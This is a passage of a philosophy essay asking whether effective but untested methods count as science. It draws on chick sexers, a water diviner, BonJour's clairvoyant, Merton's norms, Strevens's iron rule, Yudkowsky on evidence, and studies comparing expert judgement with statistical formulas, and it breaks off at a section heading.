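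Chick sexing itself is less mysterious. Farmers used to wait five or six weeks to tell males from females, until the adult feathers began to show. *Sorting sex, controlling sex* (2023) credits the Japanese geneticist Masui Kiyoshi with inventing the sorting method, and Horsey dates the discovery of the visible differences to the 1920s. The Zen-Nippon Chick Sexing School then ran two-year courses. In this kind of training, teachers point out the cues and discuss rare or confusing examples. According to The Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*, one cue is a tiny bump at the vent, which usually means the chick is male. But chicks vary so much that students need many hours of practice.

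According to Pacific Standard's *The Lucrative Art of Chicken Sexing* (2018), a good sexer is 98 per cent accurate at about a thousand chicks an hour, while a novice is wrong half the time. If half the chicks are male, the expert's skill score is (0.98 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.96.

Chick sexers often can't say how they reached a decision, but they and their customers have excellent reasons to trust it, because anyone can check it once the chicks grow up. A farmer who buys a thousand females should find about twenty cockerels among them a few weeks later, and would notice if there were two hundred. Trained sexing therefore belongs in the same cell of the grid as aspirin, with methods that work and have passed a test. To get an example of knowledge without reasons, a philosopher has to imagine an untrained sexer who has never learned how any of the chicks turned out, and who would probably be guessing.

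Horsey thinks the experts are using particular cues without noticing, as skilled readers do. In experiments he describes, psychologists asked people whether a word named a flower and then showed them the word "rows". People often said yes, apparently because they had unknowingly converted the letters into sounds and heard "rose". The well-siter could be doing something similar. But Horsey also argues that people learn such cues only if something directs their attention to the right features, and nobody knows whether anything has directed the well-siter's attention to them.

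Bird-watchers are more cautious about this kind of skill. Many can recognize a bird by its overall look, which they call its "jizz", even when it is too far away to make out any details. These identifications are reliable, but bird-watchers generally want objective confirmation. Horsey tells of a crowd that gathered to see a distant wading bird whose jizz nobody recognized. When it landed nearby, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail.

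### The argument from reasons

The case against counting untested intuition as science has three premises:

1. A method is scientific only if relying on it is rational.
2. Relying on a method is rational only if one has reason to think it reliable.
3. Untested intuition supplies no such reason.

Untested intuition is therefore not scientific, however reliable it is. But the argument does not exclude people merely because they cannot explain their judgements. Chick sexers cannot explain theirs, but they are not excluded, because people have tested their intuition.

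The third premise is nearly true by definition, but people can have indirect evidence for a method they have not tested. Suppose the next district had tested twenty women who learned to find water from the same teacher, and all had done well. The farmers would then have some reason to trust a twenty-first pupil before she had chosen a spot. The premise should therefore cover only untested intuition that also lacks indirect evidence. Her confidence would hardly count as evidence, since Alfred Adler was just as confident about the child he had never seen.

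Defenders of the effectiveness definition are most likely to reject the first premise, because they think a method can be scientific before anyone knows that it works. But they began with the idea that the word "science" marks what deserves trust, and a method can deserve trust either because it is in fact reliable or because people have good grounds for relying on it. Norman's clairvoyance deserves trust only in the first sense, which is the sense that allows the effectiveness definition to include it. So the disagreement about whether untested intuition is science is largely the disagreement between externalists and internalists, applied to the word "science".

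The second premise is plausible only if "relying" on a method means treating its answer as established. A farmer relies on the well-siter in this sense if he tells a bank that there is water on his land and borrows money on that basis. But if he has to dig somewhere, has no other advice and would pay the same for every hole, he might as well start at her spot. He doesn't need to think she is reliable, as long as he has no reason to think she is worse than chance. Scientists often follow hunches in this second way when they choose what to test.

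### Goldman's process reliabilism

Goldman would reject the second premise even on the stronger reading. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), he begins with ways of forming beliefs that we ordinarily regard as bad, including wishful thinking, hasty generalization and "mere hunch or guesswork". These produce false beliefs much of the time, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true ones. Goldman concludes that a belief is justified by the reliability of the process that caused it.

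His theory has separate rules for processes that don't start from other beliefs, such as seeing, and processes that do, such as reasoning. The first kind must produce mostly true beliefs. The second must produce mostly true beliefs when its inputs are true, and those inputs must themselves be justified. A belief can be justified even if nobody knows that the process behind it meets these conditions. Someone who learned a fact from excellent evidence and has since forgotten the evidence may still be justified in believing it, though unable to say why.

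The well-siter's hunches about water may be reliable even if hunches in general are not, so the presence of hunches on Goldman's list of bad processes does not settle her case. As the generality problem shows, it is hard to say whether her process should be judged as hunches about water or as hunches in general.

Goldman admits that reliability alone is not enough. In his example, Jones's parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him falsely that he had amnesia at seven and that his memories of that time are not genuine. Jones goes on believing the memories, which are accurate. Goldman thinks Jones is not justified, so he adds the condition that a belief is unjustified if the person had another reliable process available that would have led them to give it up. Jones had such a process, because he could have thought about what his parents told him. The condition also rules out the beliefs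 of Samantha, Casper and Maud, but apparently not Norman's, because he has no evidence that would make him change his mind.

This condition does not require the well-siter to test her method. Goldman thinks it implausible that people must use every process available to them, if that includes gathering new evidence. He has in mind processes such as recalling evidence they already have and working out what follows from it. On this account, she need not dig at the spots she walked past, but she may be at fault if she has seen a dozen dry holes and never thinks about them.

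BonJour replied with the case of Cecil, a historian who uses ordinary methods to reach the right answer to a historical question. Cecil also owns a crystal ball that is generally right about such questions but would have been wrong about this one. Goldman's condition seems to make Cecil's belief unjustified, because the ball was a reliable process available to him and using it would have changed his mind. This conclusion is hard to accept if Cecil had no reason to trust the ball.

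Cecil is also a problem for the second version of the effectiveness definition, which counts only the best available method as science. If the ball is right more often than the archives, this version counts gazing into it as science and excludes Cecil's careful work in the archives, although nobody could have told him so. A defender could say that a method is not available until people know it works, but that brings back the requirement for reasons.

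Goldman discusses a similar difficulty, in which a kindly demon makes most wishes come true. Wishful thinking would be reliable in that world, but many people would still deny that it could justify a belief. Goldman is unsure how to respond. One of his suggestions is that we call beliefs justified when they come from processes that we *believe* to be reliable. This would explain why people distrust Norman, and it brings Goldman's view a little closer to his opponents', since what people believe about a method affects whether they call its results justified. But it explains only how we classify beliefs, and Norman himself still doesn't need a reason. Goldman adds that if people in the demon's world had learned from experience that wishful thinking worked, and relied on it for that reason, their beliefs would plainly be justified. BonJour could agree, because those people would have a track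 record.

### Perception, memory and the regress of reasons

Nobody tests their eyes before using them for the first time. A young child who sees a cup believes it is there but has no opinion about how reliable eyesight is. Goldman thinks animals and young children clearly have justified beliefs, so he denies that justification requires beliefs about reliability.

Hauptli quotes an example from the philosopher Robert Fogelin that is harder to dismiss, because it concerns adults. Most people can tell without looking when their legs are slightly apart. They know nothing about the receptors in their muscles and joints that make this possible, and if they think humans have only five senses, their own view implies that they lack this one. Fogelin sees nothing irrational or irresponsible in their beliefs about their legs. If he is right, people have no general duty to examine the sources of their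 beliefs, so Norman has not neglected such a duty.

An internalist can answer that we continually test these senses in everyday life. We reach for the cup and feel it, and someone who misjudged the position of their legs would keep falling over. These checks are informal and use other senses, but Norman's story includes nothing like them. The difference is real, but it does not account for the child, who trusted her eyes before she had done much checking.

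Applied to every method, the second premise leads to a regress. If we need a reason to think a method reliable, we have to get that reason by some method, and then we need a reason to trust that one. Zalabardo sets out the problem as three principles:

1. A belief is warranted, meaning that it has whatever turns a true belief into knowledge, only if the believer has adequate evidence for it.
2. Adequate evidence consists of other warranted beliefs that the believer regards as making the first one likely to be true.
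3. A chain of beliefs that leads back to its own starting point does not provide warrant.

Nobody has infinitely many beliefs, so every chain of evidence must eventually repeat itself or stop at a belief with nothing to support it. Nobody knows anything, then, if three principles are all true: knowledge requires evidence, evidence must come from other supported beliefs, and beliefs cannot support one another in a circle. BonJour at first rejected the third principle. He later accepted it and restricted the second instead, so that some beliefs can rest on reasons that are available to the believer but do not depend on further beliefs. Externalists reject the first and hold that a reliably produced belief can end a chain even if the believer has no evidence for it.

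Anyone who uses the second premise against the well-siter therefore has to explain why it does not also rule out digging a hole and looking for water. A weaker premise would avoid this problem by saying that people need a reason to rely on a method if they can check it using methods they already rely on. The farmers can check the well-siter's answers by digging, so they should not treat those answers as established until they have. They have no comparable way to check their eyesight without using any of their senses.

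BonJour would not accept this exemption for eyesight. He asks why reliability should be enough to justify a belief that comes from the senses if it cannot by itself justify Norman's belief. This is a strong objection to a theory of justification, but a weaker one to a claim about science. The farmers, the geologist and the well-siter all accept what they see at the bottom of a hole, so they can use it to settle their disagreement about her feeling without first proving that eyesight is reliable.

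### Knowing without doing science

This suggests that whether Norman knows and whether he is doing science are separate questions. Perhaps he knows where the President is, because a reliable power gave him a true belief, but he is not doing science, because he has no reason to trust that power. BonJour denied that Norman knows. However, in a passage quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Laurence BonJour*, he allows that externalists may have a conception of knowledge to offer, while insisting that "having a reason is an essentially internalist notion". *Externalism and Conditional Reasons* notes that BonJour and Ernest Sosa set knowledge aside in their later debate and argued about rational justification.

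*Spectrum Epistemology*, a thesis on BonJour and Goldman, also takes a middle position, classing beliefs like Norman's as rational but not justified. This gives Norman some credit for his reliability, but "rational" is an odd word to use, since BonJour's main complaint was that Norman is irrational from his own point of view. Separating knowledge from science avoids this difficulty, because we can then credit Norman with a true belief from a reliable source without praising how he manages his beliefs.

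BonJour gives an example that supports the separation, though he uses it for another purpose. Someone who had discovered that Norman was reliable could use him like a thermometer. Each morning she might write down where Norman thinks the President is, then compare her list with the news. After a few months, she could use Norman to find the President on days when there was no news. She and Norman would then share many true beliefs, but only she would have investigated whether to trust them. Norman could check his own beliefs by keeping a diary, and Truetemp could check his by buying a thermometer.

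On this view, the defenders of effectiveness are right that success without reasons is real success. The well-siter may know where the water is, and farmers who ignore her may go without water because they insisted on evidence. But the defenders must give up the claim that every effective way of finding things out is science. Internalists can keep reasons as a condition on science, but they must accept that a person with no reasons may have knowledge, and may even do better than the best scientists on some question. This is incompatible with strong scientism, the view that science is the only source of knowledge.

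The word "science" was supposed to help a farmer decide whom to trust, and for that he needs a reason he can check. The definition therefore matters to him, though a defender of the effectiveness definition might reply that we have only decided how to use a word. It makes no difference to him whether the person he is judging kept the records herself or her neighbours did.

### Lugg's clairvoyant

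In *Bunkum, Flim-Flam and Quackery*, Andrew Lugg (1987) holds that a clairvoyant's predictions are pseudoscientific even when they are correct. His reason is more modest than the direct rejection of the effectiveness definition that this verdict suggests. He says that the clairvoyant could have made the same predictions without cards, tea leaves or a crystal ball, and adds in a note that a successful prediction supports a theory only if it was improbable given what people already accept. He makes a similar point about naturopathy, where a patient may recover after the treatment but not because of it.

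Lugg's reason applies to a fortune-teller who predicts that a client will worry about money this year. She will usually be right, but anyone making the same prediction would be right as often. The effectiveness definition excludes her too. Norman, however, would have had no way of knowing where the President was without his power. The first version of the effectiveness definition counts his method as science, and Lugg's reason does not show that this is wrong. To exclude Norman, Lugg would need something like the argument from reasons.

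Calling Norman a pseudoscientist would be a mistake in any case, because he doesn't promote a doctrine or present himself as an authority. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most clairvoyants do not claim to be practising science. Lugg prefers to think of pseudosciences as "radically flawed practices", whose theories, methods and techniques together make them unworthy of serious attention. Norman doesn't fit this description because he has a single belief rather than a practice.

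Lugg also compares recognizing a pseudoscientific theory with recognizing a fallacy, which we can do without knowing anything about the world. Clairvoyance has little theory, so he judges it by its procedures instead, but the comparison doesn't hold for procedures. To find out whether a clairvoyant's cards improve her predictions, someone has to test her predictions against those of people who have no cards, and she might pass that test.

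The table below shows how the first version of the effectiveness definition, Popper's testability criterion and the argument from reasons classify the four cells of the grid. Testability and reasons are only necessary conditions, so "science" in those two columns means only that the example meets the condition. Only the effectiveness definition gives different results for the last two rows.

| | Effectiveness | Testability | Reasons |
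|---|---|---|---|
| Tested, works: aspirin; the trained chicken sexer | Science | Science | Science |
| Tested, does not work: animal magnetism | Not science | Science, unless its supporters refuse to accept the result | Not science |
| Untested, works: Norman; the well-siter, if her feeling tracks water | Science | Science, if the claims are definite and the person would accept a test | Not science until someone has a reason to trust the method |
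| Untested, does not work: the well-siter, if her feeling does not track water | Not science | Science, if the claims are definite and the person would accept a test | Not science |

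## Science as a shared procedure for checking claims

A farmer who wants to know whether to trust the well-siter needs somebody to count the dry holes, but that person need not be the well-siter. Some writers think the same is true of science as a whole. In their view, science is rational because scientists check one another, and a scientist alone may be no more rational than anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the point to Settle, who wrote about science and magic in 1971. On this view, a practitioner of magic in a society without writing may reason as well as a modern scientist, but she has no colleagues or institutions to criticize her ideas. Settle thought it "almost a fallacy of division" to insist that each scientist be critically minded. That fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group is true of every member.

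The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard observed that a magician could be as critical as anybody about the details of magic, but not about magic as a whole. Similarly, the well-siter might wonder whether she was tired on the day she chose a dry spot, but she would probably need a neighbour to ask whether her feeling has anything to do with where water is.

Having critics is not enough, since astrologers have argued with one another for centuries. It also matters what rules the critics follow. The best-known list of such rules comes from the sociologist Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*. He described four norms that scientists feel bound by:

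- Universalism: scientists judge a claim by impersonal standards, whatever the nationality, race or character of the person making it.
- Communism: findings belong to the community, so discoverers can expect recognition but should not keep their discoveries secret or treat them as property.
- Disinterestedness: whatever scientists privately want, their colleagues hold them to standards that make it hard to gain from a false claim.
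- Organized scepticism: scientists suspend judgement until they have examined the evidence, even about beliefs that other institutions hold sacred.

Merton believed that scientists hardly ever committed fraud, but he saw no good evidence that unusually honest people go into science. He thought fraud was rare because other experts can verify a scientist's results and will look hard at them. He expected more abuse where people speak mainly to a public that cannot check what they say. Few people today would agree that fraud is so rare, but his explanation does not depend on that, because it implies more fraud wherever checking is weak. Checking also catches honest mistakes. The well-siter may be sincere, but farmers will still waste money on her advice if her feeling is worthless and nobody records which holes find water.

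Merton's example of someone who broke the norm of communism is Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist who left important discoveries unpublished. In the 1770s Cavendish worked out how the force between electric charges depends on distance. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the same law in 1785, while Cavendish's account appeared only in 1879, in James Clerk Maxwell's edition of his papers. Cavendish's method was excellent, so his unpublished work counts as science under the effectiveness definition. Merton noted that people admire Cavendish's talent but feel that he had a duty to share his results.

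### Openness as the criterion

Merton was describing how scientists think they ought to behave. In *To be Scientific is to be Communist*, Bright and Heesen (2023) turn one of his norms into an answer to the demarcation problem. They hold that a claim is scientific if its author makes it properly available to the scientific community and does not use property rights to stop other researchers from using or evaluating it. Claims can meet this standard to different degrees, so one claim can be more scientific than another.

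They first argue against treating "science" as a success term, a word for whatever meets our standards for good inquiry. This is close to the effectiveness definition, and they make three objections to it. One is that it excludes too much, including null results, which are studies that fail to find evidence for their hypothesis. That objection seems weak to me, because finding no benefit from a useless drug is the right result. Another is that it includes too much. Someone who looks round a room and notes the colours of the furniture is nearly always right, but it would be odd to call the result scientific knowledge.

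Their remaining objection is that the definition doesn't help in an argument. If "unscientific" only means "not good", calling Freudians' work unscientific gives them no reason to agree, because they think it is good. It is easier to establish whether somebody has published their data and answered their critics, and the two sides can do this without first agreeing about who is right.

The openness criterion classifies several groups plausibly. Alchemists who kept secret journals were not doing science. Cranks are not doing science either, because they eagerly share their theories but don't accept that anyone else may judge them. Historians are scientists if they work openly, as in the broad German sense of the word. Bright and Heesen also cite surveys in which more than 75 per cent of scientists endorsed each of Merton's norms, with support for communism reaching 95 per cent in some, although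 scientists may not always follow the norms they endorse.

Bright and Heesen's main target is commercial research, such as drug companies' in-house work. By their criterion, this research is not properly scientific if the company keeps it secret. Hansson points out in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pseudoscience that such secret research would be pseudoscientific even if its methods and results were flawless, and he thinks Bright and Heesen intended this consequence. It is still strange, because if a company chemist and a university chemist ran the same experiment equally well, the company's version would become science only once it was made public.

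Secrecy can mislead people even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a company runs twenty trials of a useless drug, and each has a one-in-twenty chance of a favourable result by luck. The chance of at least one favourable result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The company can then publish a favourable trial and withhold the rest. Even if its staff ran all twenty perfectly, doctors who read only the published one will wrongly conclude that the drug works. Bright and Heesen cite extensive evidence that companies share results selectively, for instance about the harm done by smoking.

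This shows that hiding some results can make the published record misleading, but not that each hidden trial was pseudoscience. "Pseudoscience" is an odd name for careful work that nobody is promoting. Bright and Heesen say that they have no conclusive argument, and that they offer the criterion specifically for criticizing commercial research. They also accept that sharing work does not guarantee that it is good. If the well-siter announced every spot in advance and took her neighbours' objections seriously, she would come much closer to meeting their criterion, even if she never did better than chance.

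### The iron rule

Openness lets other people examine a claim, but it does not determine which arguments they may use for or against it. The philosopher Michael Strevens thinks that restricting those arguments is what made modern science possible. His book *The Knowledge Machine* (2020) is about a rule that Strevens, in *The Iron Rule of Explanation*, states in two parts:

1. Scientists should try to settle all their arguments by empirical testing.
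2. To test two rival hypotheses, they should make an observation with a possible outcome that one hypothesis can explain, together with its supporting assumptions, and the other cannot.

Strevens illustrates the rule with two invented scientists of about 1830, Capulet and Montague. Capulet thinks heat is a fluid, and Montague thinks it is the motion of small particles. Capulet objects that the sun's heat reaches us through empty space, where there is nothing to move. Montague suggests that heat crosses space as rays and turns back into motion when it arrives. To test this, they could send heat through a pane of glass in a vacuum chamber. The glass should barely delay rays, but it should stop or slow a fluid. If the heat arrives on time, Capulet can still say that the fluid went through tiny holes in the glass. They could then test that claim with many panes stacked at different angles.

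Neither Capulet nor Montague ever has to give in. As Duhem pointed out, Capulet can always blame an assumption. But the two agree on what to do next, and each round of their argument produces more data. Strevens thinks that this agreement channels ambition into experiments. The biochemist Andrew Schally estimated that he had processed brain tissue from 160,000 pigs to obtain less than a thousandth of a gram of one hormone. According to Strevens, the desire to win kept Schally and his rival Roger Guillemin going when others gave up.

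The rule is narrower than rationality because it excludes good reasons as well as bad ones. Strevens's *The Supremacy of Observation* gives the example of William Whewell, who proposed the word "scientist" and published a long history of the sciences in 1837. Fossils had shown that whole populations of animals had disappeared and been replaced by new ones. Whewell believed that God had created the new ones, and that people could learn about God's plans from scripture and philosophy. Yet he wrote that theology "must never be allowed to influence our physics or our geology". Strevens compares this to two children looking for a lost dog, one knocking on doors and the other searching the parks, who refuse to tell each other what they have found.

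The rule applies only to official argument, in places such as journals and conference proceedings. Whewell was free to think about God while he studied fossils, and he wrote about God's part in nature in a popular book. Since most scientists today think that theology has nothing to teach geologists, his example shows only that he gave up reasons that seemed good to *him*. Strevens therefore adds a current example in *Science's Strategic Irrationality*. Many scientists, including the physicist Steven Weinberg, have thought that a theory's beauty is a sign of its truth. If they are right, the rule makes them leave real evidence out of their papers.

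Strevens thinks that science works so well because of this narrowness. Aristotle took observation seriously and preferred it to philosophy when the two conflicted, but he was usually satisfied once he could explain a broad pattern. Newton expected his theory to give the exact paths of the planets. Much of the evidence that separates a true theory from a false one is in such small details, which are dull to collect. Many clever people would rather win arguments with philosophy if they could, but under the iron rule they can win only by measuring something.

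This explanation is plausible but hard to test. Modern science developed alongside the printing press, better lenses and new mathematics. Strevens argues that these were not essential to science, but nobody can repeat the seventeenth century without the rule and compare the results.

Strevens also explains why people took so long to adopt the rule. They couldn't see how useful it was without trying it, and they had no reason to try it because it meant ignoring what looked like valuable knowledge. In his account, even Newton did not follow the rule on principle. Newton wrote more than a million words on alchemy, which he never published, and tried to calculate the date of the Second Coming, but he kept these studies out of his physics because his mind happened to work that way. He had plenty of reasons to trust experiments but no evidence that it was best to ignore everything else. If Strevens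 is right, part of the most effective procedure anyone has found for learning about nature began as Newton's untested habit.

### Evidence that science leaves out

Strevens allows scientists to have good reasons that they may not use in their papers. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence*, makes a similar distinction by comparing science with a court. Suppose a friend who is the police commissioner tells you in confidence that a certain man runs the city's crime. You would be foolish to insult that man, so the commissioner's word must be evidence. In the terms of probability theory, an observation E is rational evidence for a hypothesis H if

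P(E | H) > P(E | not H)

which means that E is more likely to occur if H is true than if it is false. But no court should imprison the man on the commissioner's word. A court that did so might convict many real criminals at first, but commissioners would begin to abuse the power, and the real criminals would hide better.

Yudkowsky thinks we have imposed extra conditions on scientific evidence for a similar reason. We want a pool of especially reliable beliefs that nobody has to accept on authority. His example is the claim that he was wearing white socks at 8:33 p.m. on 18 August 2007. His readers can reasonably believe it, and he could testify to it in court, but it isn't a scientific statement because they can't verify it by experiment. He defines science as publicly reproducible knowledge, which consists of generalizations that anyone can test on new cases.

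Yudkowsky's definition excludes history altogether. He accepts that we may believe Alexander the Great existed, but we rely on writers like Plutarch for that belief. Bright and Heesen's criterion is easier for historians to meet, because they can publish their sources and reasoning even though nobody can rerun the past. One reader asked Yudkowsky whether a paper about a single supernova would fail to be science. He replied that astronomers can use the observation as evidence for a generalization, but that the fact that a telescope recorded it is a historical truth, not a scientific one. I think astronomers would find that distinction rather artificial. However, Yudkowsky regards his definition as a practical choice, like a threshold for statistical significance, rather than a truth. He says evidence remains evidence whether or not we call it scientific.

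A careful person can therefore know something before science has confirmed it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Faster Than Science*, argues that this must happen all the time at the frontier of research. Suppose a physicist is searching about 4.3 billion equations, all equally likely at the start, for the right one. She needs enough evidence to double an equation's odds about 29 times to raise its probability to 10 per cent, but only about six more doublings to reach 90 per cent. Most of the work is done by the time she has an equation worth testing, and the official rules of science do not cover how to do it. Yudkowsky jokes that the ideal rules would not need to change even if the hypotheses came from a Ouija board driven by the digits of pi, as long as they kept passing their tests.

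If he is right, an effective method can lie outside science. A physicist who weighs hints and theoretical arguments well may often pick the right equation years before her colleagues are convinced. Unlike Norman the clairvoyant, she has reasons for her belief, but not the kind her colleagues have agreed to count.

Her colleagues are in a difficult position, though, because many physicists feel sure about an equation and most of them are wrong. In *Science Isn't Strict Enough*, Yudkowsky recalls that at eighteen he had a "stupid theory" of his own and was willing to test it, as a good scientist should be. He now thinks he would have seen that it wasn't worth testing if he had reasoned better. But he warns that such reasoning is like a long calculation, in which one mistake can ruin the answer. Someone who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, will complete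 a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time. He says that perfect reasoners would not need science as a social process. Since people are not perfect reasoners and cannot easily tell when they have gone wrong, his warning is a good argument for keeping the extra conditions.

### Checking a source and checking a claim

In an online exchange about the slogan "trust the science", the writer who began it called science our best and only method for finding the truth. A commenter objected that listening to a superforecaster is often a valid method too. Superforecasters are people who have predicted public events, such as elections, with unusual accuracy over many questions. The writer then limited his claim to general truths about the world, and later to a class of truths he could not quite describe. The commenter suggested that science is distinctive because its knowledge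 is public. People can check a scientific claim for themselves, but with a superforecaster they can check only the overall record. The commenter thought large language models are similar to superforecasters, since they may learn general truths in an unsystematic way that leaves their particular claims hard to verify.

We check a source by comparing many of its past answers with what happened. If a forecaster has given a 70 per cent chance to a hundred events and about seventy of them occurred, we have good reason to listen when she gives 70 per cent to another, but we still can't tell from her record whether that event will occur. We check a claim by looking at the evidence for that particular claim, which can mean going through the data, repeating the experiment or looking for a mistake in the argument. We can do this even if we know nothing about the person who made the claim.

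The well-siter's neighbours can check how reliable she is. If 80 of the 100 holes dug at her spots gave water, in a district where half of all spots are wet, a farmer has a good reason to dig where she tells him. He can check what she says about the pear tree only by digging there, and by then he doesn't need her advice. If he asks why she chose the pear tree over the gate, she can only say that it felt right. The geologist can show his logs, and another geologist may notice, before anyone digs, that he has misread a layer of clay.

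The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Everyone relies on sources they have checked, as scientists do when they read a thermometer, and a well-siter with a good enough record could become such a source. The geologist could then cite her feeling about the pear tree as a reading, along with his logs. But nobody would understand how her method worked, so nobody could tell from her record when something like a drought was about to make it fail.

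### Whether publicity matters only because it improves reliability

A defender of the effectiveness definition can accept nearly all of this and say that it supports her view. Scientists criticize one another, publish their data and insist on experiments, she can argue, because they get more true answers that way. If secrecy worked better, they should work in secret. On this view, publicity is a useful tool, and including it in the definition of science is like defining carpentry as work done with a hammer.

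In some simple cases, publicity matters because it improves reliability, as the defender says. Suppose the well-siter and the geologist each choose 100 spots and are right about 80 of them. A second geologist reviews the first one's logs, finds half of his mistakes and throws out those ten spots, without rejecting any good ones. Of the remaining 90 spots, 80 are right, or about 89 per cent. Nobody can do the same for the well-siter's list, because there is nothing to review.

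Suppose a company finds water at 95 of every 100 spots where it drills. It won't explain its method, but it lets anyone check the holes. Geologists who explain their methods find water at 90 of every 100. A farmer who just wants a well should hire the company. Bright and Heesen would say that the company's work is less scientific than the geologists', and I think those who define science by effectiveness can fairly reply that this makes "scientific" a poor guide to where he should dig.

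If the company also hides its results, its method is still right 95 times in 100, but the farmer has no way to know that. Suppose he must choose between this company and another that is right only half the time. Without records he can only pick one at random, and his average chance of a wet hole is 72.5 per cent. With records he can pick the better one and raise his chance to 95 per cent. Publishing the records makes his way of choosing between methods more reliable, even though it doesn't improve either method.

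The defender can therefore keep her reply only if she applies it to the farmers' whole practice of comparing methods, not to each method separately. But if the effective method is the whole practice, with its records and comparisons, then a woman who finds water without anyone keeping count is at most a promising candidate for it, even though she counted as a scientist under the first version of the effectiveness definition.

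Making work public has other benefits that a count of right answers leaves out. If the secretive company closes, its method is lost until somebody else discovers it, just as Coulomb had to rediscover a law already in Cavendish's unpublished notes. The defender could count this as power in Goldman's sense, because people can answer more questions when they can build on one another's work. But again the community gains that power, since Cavendish could answer just as many questions without publishing.

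More sharing is not always better. The philosopher Sabina Leonelli warns that treating openness simply as the sharing of resources may reduce the variety of approaches to research and make the resulting knowledge less reliable. If so, someone who defines science by its effectiveness would recommend a different kind of openness, while someone who defines it by sharing would have to call the less reliable work more scientific. Merton would not have defended openness by its results alone, since he held that scientists follow their norms partly because they believe them to be right and good. That belief may explain why Cavendish's silence seems selfish, but it doesn't show that he failed to discover anything.

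For the farmers, the kind of openness that matters most is also the easiest to provide. The well-siter doesn't have to explain her feeling or teach it to anybody, but she must name her spots before anyone digs, and somebody must record every hole.

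## What happens when intuition is tested

Researchers have measured how often human judgement is right for about a century, mostly by comparing experts with formulas. The expert reads a person's file, perhaps talks to the person, and predicts what will happen. The formula combines a few facts from the file by a fixed rule. The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about twenty of these comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula did at least as well as the expert in all of them, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996).

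### Experts against formulas

The oldest comparison is from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his age and the nature of his crime, and gave one point for each fact that experts thought favourable. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

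Prison psychiatrists also judged the men. When Burgess's tally predicted that a man would keep his parole, it was right 86 per cent of the time. Recht gives 85 and 80 per cent for two of the psychiatrists. When the tally predicted a violation, it was right 51 per cent of the time, compared with 30 and 51 per cent for the two psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl, who count three psychiatrists, describe them as slightly better than the tally at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. On either account, the psychiatrists had an advantage because they could call a case uncertain, while the tally produced a prediction for every man.

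In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and the student's school record. The counsellors had both of these, plus several more tests, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

The widest gap was in Wittman's 1941 study of patients with schizophrenia who were about to receive electroshock therapy. She scored each patient on thirty items and added up the scores, using weights she had chosen by judgement. By Grove and Meehl's figures, her scale was correct for about 81 per cent of 343 patients, and the hospital's psychiatrists were correct about 45 per cent of the time. Predicting "unimproved" for every patient would have been right 41 per cent of the time, so the psychiatrists achieved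 only about 7 per cent of the possible improvement over that base rate. Many of the thirty items were themselves impressions that psychiatrists ordinarily form, including whether a patient had an "oral-erotic" character. The psychiatrists seem to have had useful information in their impressions but combined it badly.

Grove and four colleagues later gathered every comparison they could find between experts and formulas in health and human behaviour, a total of 136 studies. Grove and Meehl counted a study for one side only if the gap was large enough to matter in practice, such as 60 per cent correct against 50. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly equal and 8 favoured the expert. Experts had extra information in most of the studies, and neither training nor experience made much difference to how they compared with the formula. The formulas' average advantage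 was modest, about 10 per cent according to *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the group's full analysis, published in 2000.

Newer evidence is less uniform. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined earlier reviews of how well people predict reoffending and found serious flaws in 89 per cent of the underlying studies. Many had used legal decisions as a stand-in for unaided judgement. The team therefore planned a new analysis and registered it in advance. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) covered 31 studies and 45,673 judgements of risk. Scoring tools predicted violent, sexual and general reoffending better than unaided judgement did, and still did so after the team allowed for weaknesses in the studies.

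*Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies of predictions about how patients would fare, and found that doctors ranked patients by risk about as well as formulas did. It measured this by the chance of ranking a patient who has the outcome above one who does not, so guessing scores 0.5. The median was 0.73 for the formulas and 0.71 for the doctors. Of 124 direct comparisons, 31 favoured the formulas, 35 favoured the doctors, and the rest showed no significant difference. The formulas gave more accurate probabilities, but only four studies compared this, and 39 of the 41 had a high risk of bias.

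Recht thinks formulas win almost by definition once everyone agrees to score predictions by how well they do on average. Suppose 70 per cent of the men with a certain record break their parole. Someone who knows only the record does best by predicting a violation for all of them, and is right 70 per cent of the time. A psychiatrist who predicts a violation for seven in ten of them, chosen by a feeling that has nothing to do with the outcome, will be right 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

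This proves only that the *best* rule for a given set of facts can't be beaten by anyone who has only those facts. Burgess had to find out by counting whether a crude tally of 21 points would beat a psychiatrist who had met the prisoner. Experts can also notice things the formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will expect him to stay at home. Meehl accepted that clinicians might be good at spotting such exceptions, but he wanted someone to count how often they were right when they thought they had spotted one.

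Inconsistency also makes experts much less accurate, because they often judge the same file differently on different days. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* describes a 1970 study in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from test profiles. He worked out a formula that imitated each clinician's judgements, then tried both on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician.

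If only the best available method counts as science, a parole psychiatrist's intuition stops being science once a points score predicts better, even if his predictions are more accurate than using the base rate alone.

### Nurses and stock pickers

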